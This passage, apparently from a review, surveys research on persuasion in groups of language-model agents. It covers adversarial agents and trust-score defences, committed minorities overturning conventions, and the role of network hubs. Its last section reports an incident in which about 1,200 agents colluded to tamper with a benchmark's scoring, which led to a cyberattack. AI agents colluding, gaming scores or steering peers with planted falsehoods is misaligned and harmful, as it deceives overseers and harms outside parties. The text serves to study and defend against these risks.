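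These results may be consistent with those of Abedini and colleagues. In their equations, too, a large group has little protection from an adversary persuasive enough to keep a fixed share of everyone's attention. Kraidia and colleagues also found that retrieving documents, even poor ones, could strengthen the attack by making flawed arguments look more credible.

A stubborn agent can mislead a group without being an adversary. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. The other two cited its reasoning 446 times as a reason for changing their verdicts, while Grok cited theirs only 27 times. An agent can also be influential without being so stubborn, as GPT-4.1 changed its verdict far more often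 than Grok did and still persuaded the others 899 times.

### Trust scores

If influence matters more than numbers, an operator can try to reduce the influence of agents that are often wrong. Abedini and colleagues did this using trust scores based on each agent's accuracy before it heard from the others. In one version, the agents first answered ten warm-up questions, and each agent's score was the square of its share of right answers, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. In the other, every score started at 0.5, and the operator updated it using a random fifth of the test questions. Abedini and colleagues then attached the sender's score to each message and prompted agents to give the highest-scoring senders the most weight.

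The test used moderately stubborn and moderately persuasive honest agents. These are the attack success figures, averaged over the three positions:

| Model | No trust scores | Scores updated on a fifth of the questions | Scores from ten warm-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
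| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Warm-up scores helped every model and cut average attack success from 0.22 to 0.07. Scores that started equal worked less well, probably because the adversary kept its influence until the operator had seen enough of its answers. They made the results worse for MiniMax-M2.5. An adversary can exploit scores fixed in advance, but continuing to update them restores part of the protection.

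The defence applies the earlier rule that more accurate agents should have more influence, without making agents less open to reliable peers. But the operator needs questions that resemble the group's real work and have known answers. An agent's record on everyday questions may be a poor predictor of how well it chooses software tools.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Research on larger populations mostly concerns conventions, which have no true answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents each chose a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. If everyone comes to choose M rather than Q, nobody is mistaken, and an agent that switches to its partners' letter is playing well. When a minority changes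 the convention, the other agents give up a habit, which is easier to justify than giving up a right answer.

For three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, with each agent having about two encounters per round. The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents initially had no preference. This bias arose from how agents reacted to past encounters. For example, after an agent had chosen M while its partner chose Q, and then Q while its partner chose M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

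Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations in which every agent used the same name, and added agents that always used another. If this committed minority was too small, the population remained mixed. Above a critical size, the whole population switched to the minority's name. The critical size was smaller when the minority promoted the name that the population would have favoured anyway.

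A simple model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose there are two names and every ordinary agent uses the one that was more common among its last five partners. If a share $p$ of the population is committed to the new name and a share $x$ of the ordinary agents currently use it, a random partner uses it with probability $q = p + (1-p)x$. At least three of five partners have to use it before an ordinary agent does, so $x$ settles where

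$$x = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5.$$

With a committed share of 10%, only about 1% of ordinary agents use the new name at any time. With a committed share of 16%, about 8% do. Just above 16.5%, the only remaining solution is $x = 1$, so everyone switches. DeGroot's rule has no such threshold, because agents move a little towards every opinion they hear, even one from a tiny minority.

Some language models choose names in roughly this way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents closely fit a rule in which an agent expects partners to do what partners have recently done. But their groups of 16 did not always agree on one name. In networks with tight clusters and long paths between them, several names tended to persist. The agents' memory, from which old encounters eventually drop out, is a form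 of inertia. A longer memory made these divided groups settle faster, but it made groups in networks with short paths settle more slowly.

### Where the minority sits

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied committed minorities in networks of 10,000 agents. Running that many live models would have been too expensive, so they used tables of how likely a model is to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. The tables covered four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Earlier work had found that such tables closely reproduce how live agents behave in this word-choice game.

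They measured the smallest committed share that overturned a convention in at least half of the runs. In the network with hubs, agents had about nine neighbours on average and the best-connected had up to 100. In the more even network, the average was about five. These are the median shares:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
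| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

As in the star networks of six agents, a minority was most effective at the hubs. But 2.6% of 10,000 agents is 260, so a single agent would usually have no lasting effect.

The exceptions depended on the model's preferences. With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents could overturn six of the nine conventions that ran against the population's usual preference. Two other Llama conventions collapsed without any committed agent. By contrast, in seven cases where the committed agents held the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed. A lone agent may therefore appear to take over a population that was about to switch anyway. Such unprompted switching resembles the drift towards a built-in opinion in earlier experiments, and researchers need a comparison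 without the committed agent to tell whether the agent caused the change.

In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, compared with 25% in an experiment with people, according to Passaro and colleagues. The type of network that better resists takeover also depends on the model. When committed agents occupied random positions, overturning the preferred convention with Phi-4 typically took 29% of the population in a complete network and 13% in a sparse one where each agent had four neighbours. With Llama, it took 24% in the complete network and 31% in the sparse one.

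### One persuader on contested questions

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) comes closer to ordinary discussion, but its 55 policy statements are contested opinions rather than facts. The experiments used networks of 18 to 42 agents, with links copied from the follower links of real Twitter users. The most-followed agent argued for a statement for ten rounds and never changed its position. After each round, the researchers recorded the probability that every other agent gave to each of seven answers, and used those probabilities to calculate that agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

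In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the agents moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. An agent in a dense network hears from many other agents, which may weaken the persuader's influence. However, the comparison includes only one dense network, which may differ from the others in more than density.

Adding a second persuader that argued the opposite changed the outcome more than anything else. Average opinions then ended near the view the model expressed without discussion, rather than near either persuader's. Opposing arguments seem to cancel out. On a factual question, that would help only if the model's own view were right.

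The persuader's influence also spread through other agents. When two persuaders competed, direct exposure to a persuader reliably predicted a change of opinion in the next round, and exposure through other agents had a smaller but measurable association with such changes. The agents seldom stated the changes of opinion that were visible in the probabilities, so an operator who reads only their messages could miss many of them.

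### Copying what other agents do

An agent can also copy what others do without changing its view of what is true. An agent that copies a teammate's cheating, for instance, may still know what an honest solution would look like. In that case, making it hold more firmly to its factual beliefs would not stop the copying, and an operator would do better to close the loophole that rewards cheating.

How far a behavior spreads can depend on what the agents are copying. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, some randomly chosen agents began by sharing a political post. In a network with hubs, between 6% and 15% of the agents had to share the post at the start for it to reach at least half of the population, depending on the post. In a very sparse network, a post supporting gun rights reached about 73% of the agents when only 1.6% shared it at the start. An agent that followed three accounts shared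 this post with a probability of 82% when one of them had shared it, so one agent's example could set off a long chain. For the other three posts, that probability was at most 23%.

### From experiments to deployed systems

The tests with factual questions probably understate the danger in one way and overstate it in another. Abedini and colleagues assigned their adversary a random wrong answer, and a real attacker could choose a more believable one. But their honest agents could only argue. An agent with access to the actual tools could have tried petFood and found that it doesn't send text messages. Where agents can run a program or look up a record, an attack's success should depend less on persuasion and more on whether any agent checks.

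The very high figures for an adversary at the hub apply when an attacker controls a coordinator that all messages pass through. If the attacker controls only one worker, the figures for a leaf are a closer match, provided the coordinator is hard to persuade. In the text-message example it wasn't, and it passed one worker's false claim on to everybody. An operator can therefore protect such a system most easily by making the coordinator check surprising claims before passing them on.

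Results from six agents may not hold for a thousand. Baumann and Starnini's agents responded to both the number and the proportion of their contacts who were sharing, so the same proportion of adversaries may have a very different effect in a larger group. The large simulations avoid this problem, but their agents choose between two words instead of holding a live discussion, so the simulations provide little evidence about how far a false but well-argued claim would spread.

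Groups of agents can also do serious harm without anyone planting an adversary among them. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and collaborated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that real agents can coordinate on misconduct in large groups, but we can't tell from the number of messages whether one agent led the others into it. Investigators would have to trace which agent first proposed each step and what the others had read before they joined in.
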